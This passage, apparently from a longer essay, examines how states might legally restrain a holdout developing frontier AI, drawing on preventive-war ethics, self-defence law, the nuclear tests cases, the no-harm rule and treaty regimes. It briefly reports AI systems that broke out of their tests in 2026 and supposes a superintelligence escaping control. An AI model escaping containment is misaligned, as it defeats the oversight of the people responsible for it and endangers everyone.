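The review would be harder. Inspectors can search a country for weapons after a war, but once members have closed a laboratory, nobody can find out whether its next system would have escaped control. Reviewers could still establish how many chips the holdout had, what it planned to train, how it tested its systems and whether members described all this honestly. They could judge whether the members' estimate was reasonable, though not whether it was right. The penalties could also punish members for acting wrongly but not opponents for blocking necessary action, since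 there would be no review if a superintelligence then killed everyone.

The fallback, a coalition of democracies, fits AI badly. China would probably be a founder of the agreement but could not join the coalition. A democracy that refused to join the agreement might still belong to the coalition and help decide how to respond to its own refusal.

In *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal* (2005), the philosopher Steven Lee argues that anyone who defends preventive force has to show how the target could be morally liable to attack for aggression that others only expect, and that Buchanan and Keohane do not show this. Banta (2018), in *Grasping neither war nor peace*, reports Buchanan's later answer that a state can be liable because it is already wrongfully imposing a dire risk. That answer seems to work better for AI than for ordinary weapons because a reckless training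 run, like Nozick's countdown, may be dangerous while it is under way.

Banta also collects several other critics' objections. David Luban fears that a general rule allowing states to attack distant threats would license too many wars, and notes that the institutions meant to prevent this do not exist. David Rodin argues that wars are so unpredictable that even careful estimates of their harm go badly wrong. Christian Reus-Smit worries that the scheme would restore a formal hierarchy among states. Buchanan replies that the danger of abuse is a reason for caution but does not settle the matter. He also expects powerful states to accept the rules because they need allies and credibility. That expectation is hard to test because nobody has tried such a scheme.

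Banta's own objection is that even if the 2003 invasion of Iraq had taken place under rules of this kind, they would not have done enough to prevent the harm that followed. One reason he gives is that a population attacked for something its government might do later has good reason to resent the attack. Destroying one data centre would cause much less harm than occupying a country, but it could increase support at home for the holdout's government and give it a strong motive to rebuild in secret, which would make its AI work harder to track.

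### Feinstein and Slaughter on a duty to prevent

Feinstein and Slaughter (2004), in *A Duty to Prevent*, go further and argue that states have an obligation to act. They start from the "responsibility to protect", which an international commission proposed in 2001. Under that doctrine, other states must step in when a government fails to protect its own people from catastrophe. Feinstein and Slaughter add a collective duty to prevent rulers without internal checks on their power from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. They want governments to act early, mostly by means short of war, such as inspections, trade controls, financial penalties and offers of security guarantees. The burden of proof would fall on the states under suspicion rather than on those that suspect them.

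They also rank the possible enforcers, with the Security Council first, then the regional organisation that the threat affects most, then another broad regional organisation such as NATO. Coalitions and single states may act only after somebody has tried the other routes in good faith. An AI agreement is not a regional organisation, so its members would probably rank near the bottom.

Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister who had co-chaired the commission that proposed the responsibility to protect, was one of their critics. In *Uneasy Bedfellows* (2004), he objected that they judged governments by their character rather than their actions, set the bar for coercion too low, asked for too little evidence and were too ready to bypass the Security Council. He also feared that linking the two doctrines would deprive the responsibility to protect of the support it needed. Evans argued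 that the less imminent a threat is and the weaker the evidence for it, the more multilateral support coercion requires.

Feinstein and Slaughter complain that existing treaties treat North Korea as if it were Norway, and they compare their proposal to gun laws that are stricter for people with criminal records. Evans replied that the law should treat the two countries alike, because states will accept only rules that apply to everybody.

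For AI, Evans has the stronger argument. A free press and independent courts may make a government less likely to use AI against its neighbours, and they help the world learn about accidents. But they do not make a system easier to control, and the systems that broke out of their tests in 2026 belonged to companies in a democracy. Feinstein and Slaughter also exempt China, because they think the duty should apply only where acting on it can do some good. Applied to AI, this exemption would excuse the most dangerous developers because nobody is strong enough to restrain them. Feinstein and Slaughter's shift in the burden of proof seems worth keeping, as long as it applies to every developer above some level of capability, including those in member states.

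### Self-defence and the strike of 1981

Members might avoid these difficulties by claiming to defend only themselves. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Under Article 51, a state has an inherent right of individual or collective self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The state must immediately report what it does to the Council, and the right lasts only until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace.

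Lawyers disagree about how early a state may use force in self-defence. Terry Gill, a professor of military law, sets out the main positions in the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025). Most accept that a state may use force before it is attacked if there is clear evidence that an attack is coming soon. A few would also allow force against an attack that might come at some unknown date, at least where weapons of mass destruction are involved, but Gill thinks this would make self-defence almost the same as preventive war.

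Some lawyers judge imminence by opportunity instead of time, asking whether this is the last chance to stop an attack. As Völkerrechtsblog explains it, this reading requires that the enemy has irrevocably committed itself to attacking and that no peaceful alternative remains. A minority accepts even looser claims. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law*, for example, argues that Israel's strikes on Iran in June 2025 met the test, given intelligence about Iranian plans.

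A dangerous training run might well offer the last chance to act, because nobody may be able to recall a superintelligence once it has escaped. But the law of self-defence is about attackers, and the worst AI accident might not involve one. The holdout has not committed itself to attacking anyone, and it may sincerely hope that its system will be safe. Nozick's test, by contrast, favours intervention, because it depends on whether disaster would need a further decision, and an accident might not.

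In June 1981, Israel bombed a nuclear reactor in Iraq and defended the strike as self-defence against a future nuclear attack. In *Resolution 487 (1981)*, the Security Council strongly condemned the strike as a clear violation of the UN Charter. All fifteen members voted in favour, including the United States, Israel's close ally. The Council also held that Iraq was entitled to redress and affirmed every state's right to develop nuclear technology for peaceful purposes.

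The Council also noted that Iraq had belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1970 and that international inspectors had found its safeguards satisfactory. Israel had never joined, and the Council called on it to open its own nuclear facilities to inspection. The case is therefore an awkward precedent for AI members who keep their laboratories closed. It would help a holdout that had already let inspectors in much more than one that refused. Inspection is no guarantee, however. Feinstein and Slaughter name Iraq among the states that developed advanced nuclear programmes despite the treaty.

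Supporters of a superintelligence ban prefer a more recent precedent. *If Anyone Builds It* cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 as evidence that the world already enforces limits by force. But Gill concluded that the Israeli and American strikes were not lawful self-defence, because there was no open sign that Iran was preparing a nuclear attack and negotiations were still under way.

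The two countries attacked Iran again, on a much larger scale, in February 2026. According to Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026), there was a broad consensus among international lawyers that the attack went beyond Article 51, while many Western governments reacted mildly or even supportively. These reactions are evidence that powerful states can use preventive force without much condemnation from their friends, but only weak evidence that these states have a right to do so, especially since China and Russia condemned the attack outright.

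Khachatryan (2026), in *The Best Available Self-Defense*, finds a deeper problem in the same war. Article 51 treats self-defence as a temporary measure until the Security Council takes over. That arrangement fails when one of the combatants has a veto. In March 2026 the Council demanded that Iran stop attacking seven of its neighbours, but its resolution did not mention the American and Israeli strikes that had started the war. An AI agreement led by the United States and China would put two veto-holders on the same side. If they bombed a data centre in a state that refused to join, that state would have to appeal to a Council that could not act without their consent.

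### Whether self-defence is enough

Morally, self-defence makes the all-affected principle unnecessary in an emergency. If my neighbour's fuse is burning, I may put it out to save myself without claiming to speak for the rest of the building. Members could likewise stop a training run that was very likely to kill them without holding a vote. Some treaty supporters rely on self-defence in this way. For example, *Article XII*, a draft clause on "Protective Actions" from If Anyone Builds It, is based on Article 51 of the UN Charter.

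Nozick's argument has the same problem. Every state at risk has the same right, including against members, and there is nobody to settle a dispute with a holdout that sincerely puts the risk near zero. This may not matter if the danger is clear to any fair observer. The all-affected principle still matters in doubtful cases, which are likely to be more common, because somebody has to choose how much risk everyone will live with.

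Self-defence is also a right to end a particular danger, and Article 51 makes it explicitly temporary. It gives the defender no lasting authority over the other state. The danger from frontier AI would last for as long as people had the chips and the knowledge to build it, so members would want a cap, inspectors and a way of sharing out the permitted computing power, perhaps for decades. That would give them a lasting part in governing the holdout's AI work, and the holdout's people could fairly ask for a part in governing the members' AI work.

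## Affected states against a non-party in court

States that fear a holdout don't have to judge the dispute themselves if they can take it to court. Australia and New Zealand tried this in 1973, when France was testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the Pacific. Ten years earlier, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had agreed on a treaty banning such tests, and more than a hundred countries had since joined it. France had declined to join, as a country might decline to join an AI agreement.

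### The claims and the evidence

France tested nuclear weapons in six of the seven years from 1966 to 1972, mainly at Mururoa, an atoll about 6,000 kilometres east of the Australian mainland. Australia asked the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, to declare further tests unlawful and order France to stop. New Zealand filed a similar case on the same day.

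The International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1973), an interim order, lists three claims by Australia. Australia said that its people, "in common with other States and their peoples", had a right to be free from atmospheric tests by any country. It also said that fallout landing on its territory without its consent violated its sovereignty, including its right to decide whether its people should be exposed to artificial radiation. Finally, it complained of interference with ships and aircraft on the high seas.

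The first claim is close to the reversal, since it gives everyone a right against a danger that one state creates. The second is more like a homeowner's veto. It covers only what lands on Australian soil, but Australia would not have to show that its interests outweighed France's.

The radiation doses were small. France pointed out that Australia's own radiation committee had reported from 1967 to 1972 that the fallout was no danger to public health. Australia replied that scientists could measure radioactive material in food and in people, that any injury would be irreparable, and that the tests caused public anxiety. A newly elected Labor government had dissolved the committee and asked the Australian Academy of Science for a new report.

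Fallout is hard to compare with frontier AI. The fallout certainly reached Australia, and the dispute was about whether such a small amount mattered. An AI catastrophe would matter, but nobody can measure how likely one is, and a training run may send nothing across a border until something goes wrong.

### An order that France ignored

The Court can decide a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. France had accepted it in general terms but in 1966 excluded disputes about national defence. Australia therefore relied mainly on a 1928 treaty on the peaceful settlement of disputes, which both countries had joined. France considered that treaty defunct, told the Court that it plainly had no jurisdiction, and sent nobody to the hearings.

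On 22 June 1973, six weeks after Australia filed its case, the Court ordered by eight votes to six that France should avoid tests that deposited fallout on Australian territory until it had decided the case. It made a matching order for New Zealand. The Court acted because the evidence did not rule out that Australia could later prove irreparable damage, and it made no finding that the fallout was harmful. The Court saw no need for interim protection of the other rights Australia claimed, including a right Australia said it shared with the whole world.

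That standard of evidence would be very favourable to people at risk from AI, but the Court has since become stricter and now requires a plausible right and a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm. A court could still in principle act before a holdout finished building, since the Court took six weeks and, according to Finke, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken four months.

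But France tested again that July and August, and from June to September 1974. Australia told the Court that it had recorded fallout from both series.

### A promise instead of a ruling

During 1974 French officials began to say that France could soon move its tests underground, and in July the President said that the current series of atmospheric tests would be the last. In December the International Court of Justice (1974) held by nine votes to six that these public statements legally bound France, although France had made them to the world at large and nobody had formally accepted them. Because Australia had wanted the tests to stop, the court found that its claim no longer had any object and that it did not need to decide whether the tests had been lawful.

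Several judges thought this was wrong. Federico de Castro, of Spain, thought France had only stated its current policy, and he saw no sign that it meant to bind itself as firmly as it would by treaty. Sir Garfield Barwick, the Chief Justice of Australia, whom his government had appointed to sit in the case, argued that a promise that admitted nothing could not settle a dispute about legal rights. He also could not see how the Court could bind France without first deciding that it had jurisdiction.

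Barwick's first objection seems right, and it would matter for AI. A holdout that made a promise like France's to halt one project would have conceded nothing about the next. France's promise did not cover underground tests, which France resumed in 1995. New Zealand then asked the Court to reopen the case, but the Court refused because its 1974 judgment had concerned only atmospheric tests.

France has not tested in the atmosphere since 1974, though it never joined the 1963 treaty. How much the lawsuit contributed is unclear. Isaac Forster, a judge from Senegal, called the move underground "simply a technical step forward" that was due anyway. France could also keep its weapons programme while giving up only the tests that sent fallout abroad. A country that refuses to join an AI agreement and is asked to cancel a training run may have no comparable alternative.

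Under the ruling, a holdout that will not sign an agreement written by its rivals could still bind itself by a public declaration, without appearing to submit to them. Other states would be legally entitled to hold it to its word. But a declaration does not come with inspectors, so people abroad would still depend on the holdout's honesty.

### Whether one state may sue for all

The Romans allowed any citizen to bring certain lawsuits on behalf of the public. Australia's first claim looked like such a suit, which lawyers call an *actio popularis*. The Court had said in 1966 that international law did not recognize a right to bring one. But in 1970, in a case about a Canadian company that supplied electricity in Spain, it said that states owe some duties to the international community as a whole, including those that come from the bans on genocide and slavery. Lawyers call these duties *erga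 omnes*, "towards all". The Court said that all states have a legal interest in protecting the rights involved because those rights are so important.

In their opinions on the 1974 judgment, the judges disagreed about what followed from this. De Castro thought the 1970 remark should be read with caution, and that Australia had no legal right to speak for the international community and could sue only over fallout on its own land. The French judge, André Gros, also rejected an *actio popularis*, and added that the accumulation of fallout was a worldwide problem. Four of the dissenters would have left the matter for a full hearing, where the Court could first decide whether a general ban on atmospheric tests existed and then whether it gave every state a right to sue. Barwick would also have postponed the question.

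Sture Petrén, of Sweden, doubted that there was any such ban. Custom binds states that have signed no treaty, but it forms only when states act in a certain way because they believe the law requires it. China had recently exploded a powerful bomb in the atmosphere, and most countries that received fallout from atmospheric tests had not protested that the tests broke the law. A court would likewise have little practice from which to infer a ban on building frontier AI if no state capable of building it had held back because it thought the law required it to.

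Gros also made a version of the symmetry objection. Britain had exploded its first atomic bomb off the Australian coast in 1952 with the help of Australia's navy and air force, and in 1962 Australia had allowed the United States to use Christmas Island for more than 20 tests. Gros concluded that Australia had disqualified itself, because it could not call France's tests unlawful while treating its allies' tests as lawful. This seems too harsh on a country that had since joined the test ban. The objection would be much stronger against members of an AI agreement who sued a holdout while their own companies were still training comparable systems.

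The law on standing has moved towards Australia's position since then. In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, proposed that any state may demand an end to a breach of a duty owed to all, even if the breach has not injured it. The Court has applied a similar idea to duties under treaties. In 2022 it let The Gambia sue Myanmar over the alleged genocide of the Rohingya, although the victims were not Gambians, because both countries had joined the Genocide Convention.

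A state's right to complain does not, however, give the Court jurisdiction over the state it accuses. In a 1995 case about East Timor, the Court held that it cannot rule against a state that has not consented to its jurisdiction, even when the duty in question is owed to everyone. Fiji's request to join the case against France lapsed with the main claim, but one judge, whose declaration appears beside the *Joint declaration by Judges Dillard and Sir Humphrey Waldock* (1974), would have refused it anyway because no agreement gave the Court jurisdiction between Fiji and France.

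### The duty to prevent harm across borders

Australia's second claim had firmer support. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged crops and forests across the border in Washington State. The United States and Canada agreed to arbitration, and the tribunal held that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another, if clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. It awarded compensation and set limits on the smelter's sulphur dioxide emissions that varied with the weather and the season. De Castro thought the analogy with fallout was obvious.

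The no-harm rule requires a state to prevent activities under its control from causing significant harm to other states. The state must show due diligence, meaning the care expected of a responsible government in its position, including in how it regulates private companies. A state that takes this care has not broken the rule if an accident happens anyway. A state might also break some of its duties through carelessness, even if no accident happens.

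De Castro cited an old Swiss case in which shooting ranges in one canton endangered people in another, and the federal court closed the ranges until there was adequate protection. In 2015 the International Court of Justice found that Costa Rica had broken international law by building a road beside a river on the border with Nicaragua without first assessing the environmental risk. The court ruled this way even though Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. Courts can therefore treat careless risk-taking as a wrong without settling the philosophers' dispute over whether risk alone is a harm.

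The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on hazardous activities cover activities with a low probability of disastrous harm as well as those with a high probability of significant harm. A state should require prior authorisation for such an activity, assess the risk and notify the states that may be harmed. It should then wait up to six months for their reply and consult them. If they cannot agree, the state may still authorise the activity, as long as it takes the other states' interests into account.

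This gives affected states a right to be heard but no veto. The Court ruled similarly in 2010 on a dispute over pulp mills on the river between Argentina and Uruguay. Uruguay had broken its duty to inform Argentina before authorising the mills, but the Court found no proof that the mill in operation had caused unlawful pollution and did not order Uruguay to dismantle it. A holdout could comply with most of these procedures and then start its training run. The duty of due diligence itself might still stop the run, if it were so dangerous that no careful government would allow it.

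### The climate opinion of 2025

In July 2025 the Court gave a unanimous advisory opinion on climate change, which the UN General Assembly had requested after a campaign led by Vanuatu. Advisory opinions are not binding, but governments and other courts take them seriously. The Court held that the duty to prevent significant harm to the environment applies to greenhouse gases and binds every state, whether or not it has joined the climate treaties. It also said that judging a risk requires considering both how probable the harm is and how severe it would be.

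Treaties bind only the states that join them, so the judges could not apply the climate treaties to everyone. Instead, they used the treaties as evidence of what care requires. A state that fully complies with the treaties has probably come close to meeting its customary duties. A state that has not joined may meet those duties by cooperating in an equivalent way. Otherwise, it bears the full burden of showing that its own policies are good enough.

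This part of the opinion is the most useful for the reversal, because an AI agreement could work in the same way, as a standard of reasonable care. A holdout could refuse to sign, but it would then have to show that its precautions were as good as those the agreement required. This approach would also protect an excluded state, which could meet the standard without accepting a text it had no part in writing.

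The comparison has limits because almost every state belongs to the UN climate convention, and the science of warming rests on decades of measurement that governments have reviewed. A treaty between NATO and China would have much less claim to represent what the world considers reasonable. Its members could also write a standard that favored their own companies, so a court would have good reason to examine how they reached it.

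The Court also held that states owe the duty to protect the climate to everyone. Any state may therefore demand that another stop a breach, give assurances that it will not repeat it, and make reparation to those harmed. Only injured states can claim reparation for themselves. This is close to Locke's view that anyone may enforce the law but only the victim may collect compensation.

The Court reasoned that all states share an interest in global commons such as the atmosphere and the high seas. Human survival seems an even stronger common interest, and an argument from extinction would fit well with the Court's 1970 reference to the importance of the rights involved. But it would go beyond anything the Court held in 2025, and a holdout would contest it.

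### Why the Marshall Islands lost

The Marshall Islands, where the United States carried out 67 nuclear tests between 1946 and 1958, sued all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice in 2014. It argued that they had failed in their duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith. Six had not accepted the Court's jurisdiction, so only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead. India and Pakistan had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the Marshall Islands relied on customary international law in its cases against them.

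In October 2016 the Court dismissed all three cases before reaching the merits. It held that no legal dispute existed when the Marshall Islands sued, because the three governments could not have known that it specifically opposed their conduct. Two months before suing, the Marshall Islands had told an international conference that nuclear-armed states were failing to meet their legal obligations, but the Court found this statement too general to establish a dispute. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the President's casting vote decided it.

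Australia had done better on this point in January 1973, when it sent France a diplomatic note stating that the tests were unlawful and that it would seek legal remedies if they continued. Gros thought even this came too late to create a real dispute, because Australia had expressed only regret and concern over the previous decade. A state worried about a holdout's AI should therefore tell the holdout, early and by name, which conduct breaks which duty. General speeches about AI risk at the United Nations would probably not be enough.

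The Marshall Islands case was also weaker because it asked the Court to make nuclear powers negotiate disarmament, which no state could have achieved alone. A suit against one holdout over one planned training run would be more like the Australian case, because it would concern a specific activity that the defendant could stop.

### Applying the duty to frontier AI

A lawyer could build a reasonable case against a careless holdout from these materials. The activity takes place on its territory and under its laws. Catastrophe is a standard example of harm that counts even at a low probability, and the Court's emphasis on severity supports this. Since due diligence depends on what a government knows, the warnings of the UN's scientific panel and the break-ins of 2026 make it harder for any government to say it could not have foreseen the danger. At a minimum, the holdout would seem to owe other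 states a serious risk assessment before its largest training runs.

The rule is harder to apply to AI because lawyers developed it for things like smoke and polluted water. The Commission's 2001 articles cover harm through "physical consequences", but an AI system that escaped control would first spread as data. Governments also disagree about whether due diligence is a binding duty for activities in cyberspace. Britain said in 2021 that state practice had not yet established a specific rule requiring it. These problems are smaller if an AI system shut down a hospital or released a pathogen, because those consequences are physical even if the system spread as data.

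Proof would be even harder. The Trail tribunal had damaged crops to examine, and the climate judges had records of each country's emissions. Judges in an AI case would have expert risk estimates that differ by factors of thousands. They could avoid choosing between them by asking whether the holdout had tested its system, secured its laboratory and told its neighbours, as a careful developer would. A case about bad procedure would therefore be much easier to win than a case that the whole project is too dangerous.

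The no-harm rule binds members too. If an American company's model broke into another country's servers, that country could show that something had crossed its border. No state could show this against a non-party that has not yet trained anything. If the rule covers frontier AI, the states that now host the leading laboratories are the natural first defendants.

### What a court could order, and who would obey

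If a holdout had accepted the Court's jurisdiction, the judges could order it to pause a training run while they heard the case. In their final judgment, they could declare that it had broken its duties, require it to assess the risk and consult the affected states, order it to stop an unlawful activity, and award compensation for damage already done. The holdout would not have agreed to the limits these orders put on its work, but it would have agreed earlier to let the Court judge it. That makes such limits much easier to defend than limits that members impose on their own authority.

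The Court's reliance on consent is also its main weakness. Fewer than half of UN members accept its general jurisdiction, many of them with exceptions, and Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council that does. States can also withdraw their consent. France left the 1928 treaty in January 1974, while the Australian case was still open, and Britain left a month later. In 2017 Britain changed the terms of its acceptance to exclude most cases like the one the Marshall Islands had brought. A holdout planning a dangerous project would probably withdraw or narrow its consent before anyone could sue.

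Even a binding order may have little effect. The Court settled in 2001 that its interim orders are binding, which had been unclear when France ignored one. In March 2022 it ordered Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine, but Russia continued them. If a state disobeys a final judgment, the other side can go to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto any action, as the United States did in 1986 after losing a case brought by Nicaragua. The Court could not close a data centre itself, and its judgment would bind only the states in the case, so it could not set a worldwide cap.

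An advisory opinion does not require the consent of the states concerned, because the General Assembly can request one by a vote. In the climate proceedings, 96 states addressed the judges, including large emitters and island states that may disappear under the sea. A similar request about AI would give holdouts, members and countries with no AI industry an equal right to be heard on what care the law requires, before anyone tried to enforce it.

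## Treaties that restrict states which have not joined

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and an international court usually needs a state's consent to judge it. Governments have still used treaties to put pressure on outsiders over nuclear war, the ozone layer and the loss of tuna. Members of an AI agreement would probably borrow from these treaties, so it matters how each one treated outsiders and whether that worked.

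### No duties without consent

The basic rule is that treaties neither harm nor benefit third parties (*pacta tertiis nec nocent nec prosunt*). *Regional Enforcement Action under the United Nations Charter* (McNeill, 1975) cites a 1929 ruling by the predecessor of the International Court of Justice that the Treaty of Versailles bound Switzerland, which had never joined it, only as far as Switzerland had accepted it.

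The modern rule is in Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* of 1969, under which a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent. Under Article 35, an outsider must expressly accept an obligation in writing. Under Article 36, the parties may presume that an outsider agrees to a right they give it unless it indicates otherwise, and under Article 37 they cannot revoke that right without its consent if they meant it to last. Members of an AI agreement could therefore give every country a permanent right to inspect their laboratories without collecting more signatures, but they could not cap a holdout's training runs without its written acceptance.

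Article 38 also allows a treaty rule to become customary law and so bind states that never joined. The climate judges relied on custom when they considered states outside the climate treaties. But custom usually forms slowly, and most lawyers think it does not bind a state that has objected persistently from the start, as a holdout presumably would.

Members might instead press the holdout to sign. Under Article 52, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in breach of the UN Charter. At the conference that wrote the convention, a group of mostly developing countries wanted to add economic and political pressure. Western governments resisted, and the conference settled for a separate declaration condemning such pressure. A holdout's signature would therefore be void if members obtained it by threatening to bomb its data centres, but probably valid if they obtained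 it by cutting off its trade.

### The UN Charter and non-members

The founders of the United Nations feared another world war, which a state outside the organisation could start as easily as a member. Article 2(6) of the United Nations Charter therefore requires the organisation to ensure that non-members follow its principles "so far as may be necessary" for peace and security. Those principles include settling disputes peacefully and not attacking other states.

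According to McNeill, several delegations at the founding conference in 1945 worried that this contradicted customary law. Belgium proposed adding that the UN's authority over outsiders came from the international legal community, but the conference did not adopt the idea. The jurist Hans Kelsen later called the article a "revolutionary" extension of the organisation's powers. McNeill and most of the writers he surveys read it more modestly, as placing a duty on the UN and not on the outsiders.

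The case of Southern Rhodesia supports the modest reading. From 1965 the Security Council called for measures against its white minority government, which had declared independence from Britain. Switzerland, not yet a UN member, replied that as a neutral state it could not submit to mandatory sanctions. West Germany adopted measures similar to those the Council had called for, but pointed out that it was not a member either. The Council did not contradict either state.

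If a state outside the UN is a party to a dispute before the Security Council, the UN Charter requires the Council to invite it to the discussion, without a vote. In June 1950, after North Korea invaded South Korea, the Council heard South Korea but rejected a Yugoslav proposal to hear North Korea as well, though neither country belonged to the UN. It also recommended that members help repel the attack. The invasion already under way may excuse the refusal, but the precedent gives a holdout state less reason to expect a hearing.

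The founders also wanted outsiders to be able to join easily. McNeill writes that they never intended a closed association that claimed a right to intervene in everyone else's affairs. Almost every state has since joined, so Article 2(6) has lost most of its importance.

Smaller groups have less authority. In October 1962 the United States blockaded Cuba to keep out Soviet missiles, with the backing of the Organization of American States, a regional body to which the Soviet Union did not belong. McNeill argues that the blockade broke the Charter because the Security Council had not authorised it. With that authorisation, the Soviet Union would have had to accept the blockade, though it could have vetoed any such decision. If NATO and China made an AI agreement, they would be in a similar position to the American states. They could keep their own chips at home, but they would need the Council's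 authority to stop another country's ship carrying chips to a state that had not joined.

### Resolution 1540 and the charge of legislating

In April 2004 the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) required all states to refuse to help non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to pass and enforce laws against their attempts, and to control the storage and export of related materials. The Council was responding to the danger that terrorists might acquire such weapons. Existing treaties mainly covered governments, and Pakistan had recently uncovered a smuggling network that involved some of its own nationals.

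Strictly speaking, the resolution was not an exception to the third-state rule, because every UN member has promised in Article 25 of the Charter to carry out the Security Council's decisions. But members had not agreed to the particular duties it imposed, and some had refused to join the weapons treaties. New Zealand's delegate saw it as an advantage that the resolution would restrain states that had deliberately stayed outside those treaties.

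The UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004), an open debate six days before the vote, shows that many governments were uneasy. More than a quarter of the UN's members asked to speak. Pakistan questioned whether the Council had any right to prescribe laws, and thought it a poor overseer of disarmament because five of its members had both nuclear weapons and vetoes. Algeria accepted that the threat was urgent but said the Charter gave the Council no mandate to legislate for the world. India asked who would "monitor the monitors", and wanted the committee following up the resolution to include some states from outside the Council.

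The Philippines, which later co-sponsored the resolution, said that it had no such weapons but would have the same duties as countries that did. Its delegate stated the all-subjected principle directly, saying "Those who are bound should be heard." Defenders of the resolution mostly argued that the matter was urgent. Singapore agreed that a treaty would be ideal but said that negotiating one could take years.

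The sponsors revised the draft three times. Pakistan, which had a seat on the Council that year, explained at the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004) that the changes had allowed it to vote in favour. The text now made clear that no state had to join a treaty and that the rules would not apply to past conduct. All 15 members supported it, but India still objected. Nambiar (2004), in *Letter dated 27 April 2004 from the Permanent Representative of India*, wrote that India could not accept duties from treaties it had not signed, and that the Charter did not envisage the Council making law.

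The objectors therefore won real changes but not the argument about authority. The hearing probably helped, because the Council depended on these governments to carry out the resolution. The resolution also invited richer states to help those that lacked laws or trained staff. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) noted that the resolution did not authorise force and that its effect would depend largely on whether states implemented it. More than 180 countries have since reported to the Council's committee, whose mandate now runs to 2032, but many still have gaps in their laws. No terrorist group is known to have built a nuclear weapon, though Pakistan had already argued that one was unlikely to do so.

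The resolution has a large gap as a model for limiting a holdout state, because it covers only people "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". A similar resolution on AI would require a holdout state to close an unlicensed laboratory, but not one that it ran or licensed itself.

The Council has gone further against individual governments. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a weapon in 2006. The Council then ordered it to abandon its nuclear programme, demanded that it return to the treaty, and imposed sanctions. North Korea has carried out at least five more tests since.

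### Trade in chemicals that destroy ozone

Until the 1990s, refrigerators and spray cans commonly contained chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. In 1987 a group of governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut back on these chemicals. But manufacturers could move to countries that had not joined and sell the chemicals from there.

They responded with Article 4. UNEP's *Article 4* reproduces the amended version, which required members to stop importing the main chemicals from non-parties from 1990 and stop exporting to them from 1993. Members also agreed to restrict imports of products that contained the chemicals, discourage exports of the technology for making them, and offer no new subsidies for such exports. These limits on technology did not apply to equipment that would reduce emissions. Members of an AI agreement could make a similar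 exception, withholding what a non-party needs for dangerous training runs while still sharing tools for testing and securing its systems.

A non-party was exempt from the trade bans if a meeting of the parties found that it fully complied with the limits and had supplied the data to prove it. According to IIASA, a research institute in Austria, a ten-member committee assessed data from non-parties that wanted the exemption. UNEP's *Decisions on non-Parties in compliance with the Protocol* records that the parties applied it to Colombia in 1992. The exemption is close to the climate judges' view that a state may do its duty by equivalent means. But the parties themselves decided who complied, so an outsider had to rely on the states that could restrict its trade to judge it fairly.

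Under the bans, even a member of the protocol counted as a non-party for any chemical whose limits it had not accepted. An AI agreement that tightened its cap in stages could apply the same rule to a founding member that rejected the latest stage.

Joining also brought benefits. The treaty's original text, printed in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), allowed a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year to delay its cuts. From 1990, richer members also paid into a fund that helped poorer members change their factories. These payments look much like the compensation Nozick required, although poor countries received them for joining, not for being restrained.

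By the usual measures, the Montreal Protocol worked. Every UN member has joined, the world has phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the planet to recover by about 2040. It is harder to say how much the trade bans contributed. The economist Scott Barrett gives them much of the credit for bringing countries in, and South Korea, whose exporters had a good deal to lose, joined in 1992. But companies had also found affordable substitutes, and the treaty's fund lowered the cost of joining. A government that wants the strongest AI systems has no comparable substitute yet, because nobody knows how to build a safe system of the same ability.

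### Joining or staying off the fishing grounds

Every state is in principle free to fish on the high seas. Some stocks, such as tuna, move between national waters and the open ocean, so a few boats from countries outside any arrangement can undo everyone else's restraint. Under the United Nations' *Fish Stocks Agreement* (1995), regional organisations set limits for these stocks. Article 8 gives access only to states that join the relevant organisation or agree to apply its rules. Under Article 17, a state that does neither must still cooperate in conserving the fish and may not license its ships to catch them. The other states may take lawful measures to deter ships that fish anyway.

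This rule applies mainly to states that have joined the 1995 UN Fish Stocks Agreement but not the relevant regional fisheries organisation, so they consented to it in advance. A state outside both has only the general duty to cooperate under the law of the sea. China, which has the world's largest distant-water fleet, had signed but not ratified the agreement by 2024.

The agreement is more open to new members than the other regimes. Any state with a "real interest" in a fishery may join the organisation that manages it, and the organisation's terms may not exclude such states or discriminate against them. Developing countries can also get help from an assistance fund, which the European Union has used to pay for a three-year training project (United Nations, 2024).

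However, the agreement does not define "real interest", and a newcomer may find that earlier members have already divided the catch. A United Nations report in 2003 listed new members, real interest and the allocation of fishing opportunities among the main constraints on implementing the agreement. A country that joined an AI agreement ten years late could likewise get a seat and a vote but hardly any of the permitted computing power, so the right to join would not be worth much to an excluded state.

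Trade pressure on outsiders helped the Atlantic tuna commission gain members, but it did not stop members from overfishing. In the late 1990s members stopped importing bluefin tuna from Belize, Honduras and Panama because boats flying those countries' flags were ignoring the commission's limits. All three countries later joined, and members lifted the ban on Panama soon after it did. But the bluefin kept declining, largely because members set their own quotas above the scientists' advice and then exceeded them. A review ordered by the commission reported in 2008 that many people regarded its handling of bluefin as an international disgrace. The stock recovered only after members accepted much stricter limits on themselves.

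### Nuclear suppliers and India

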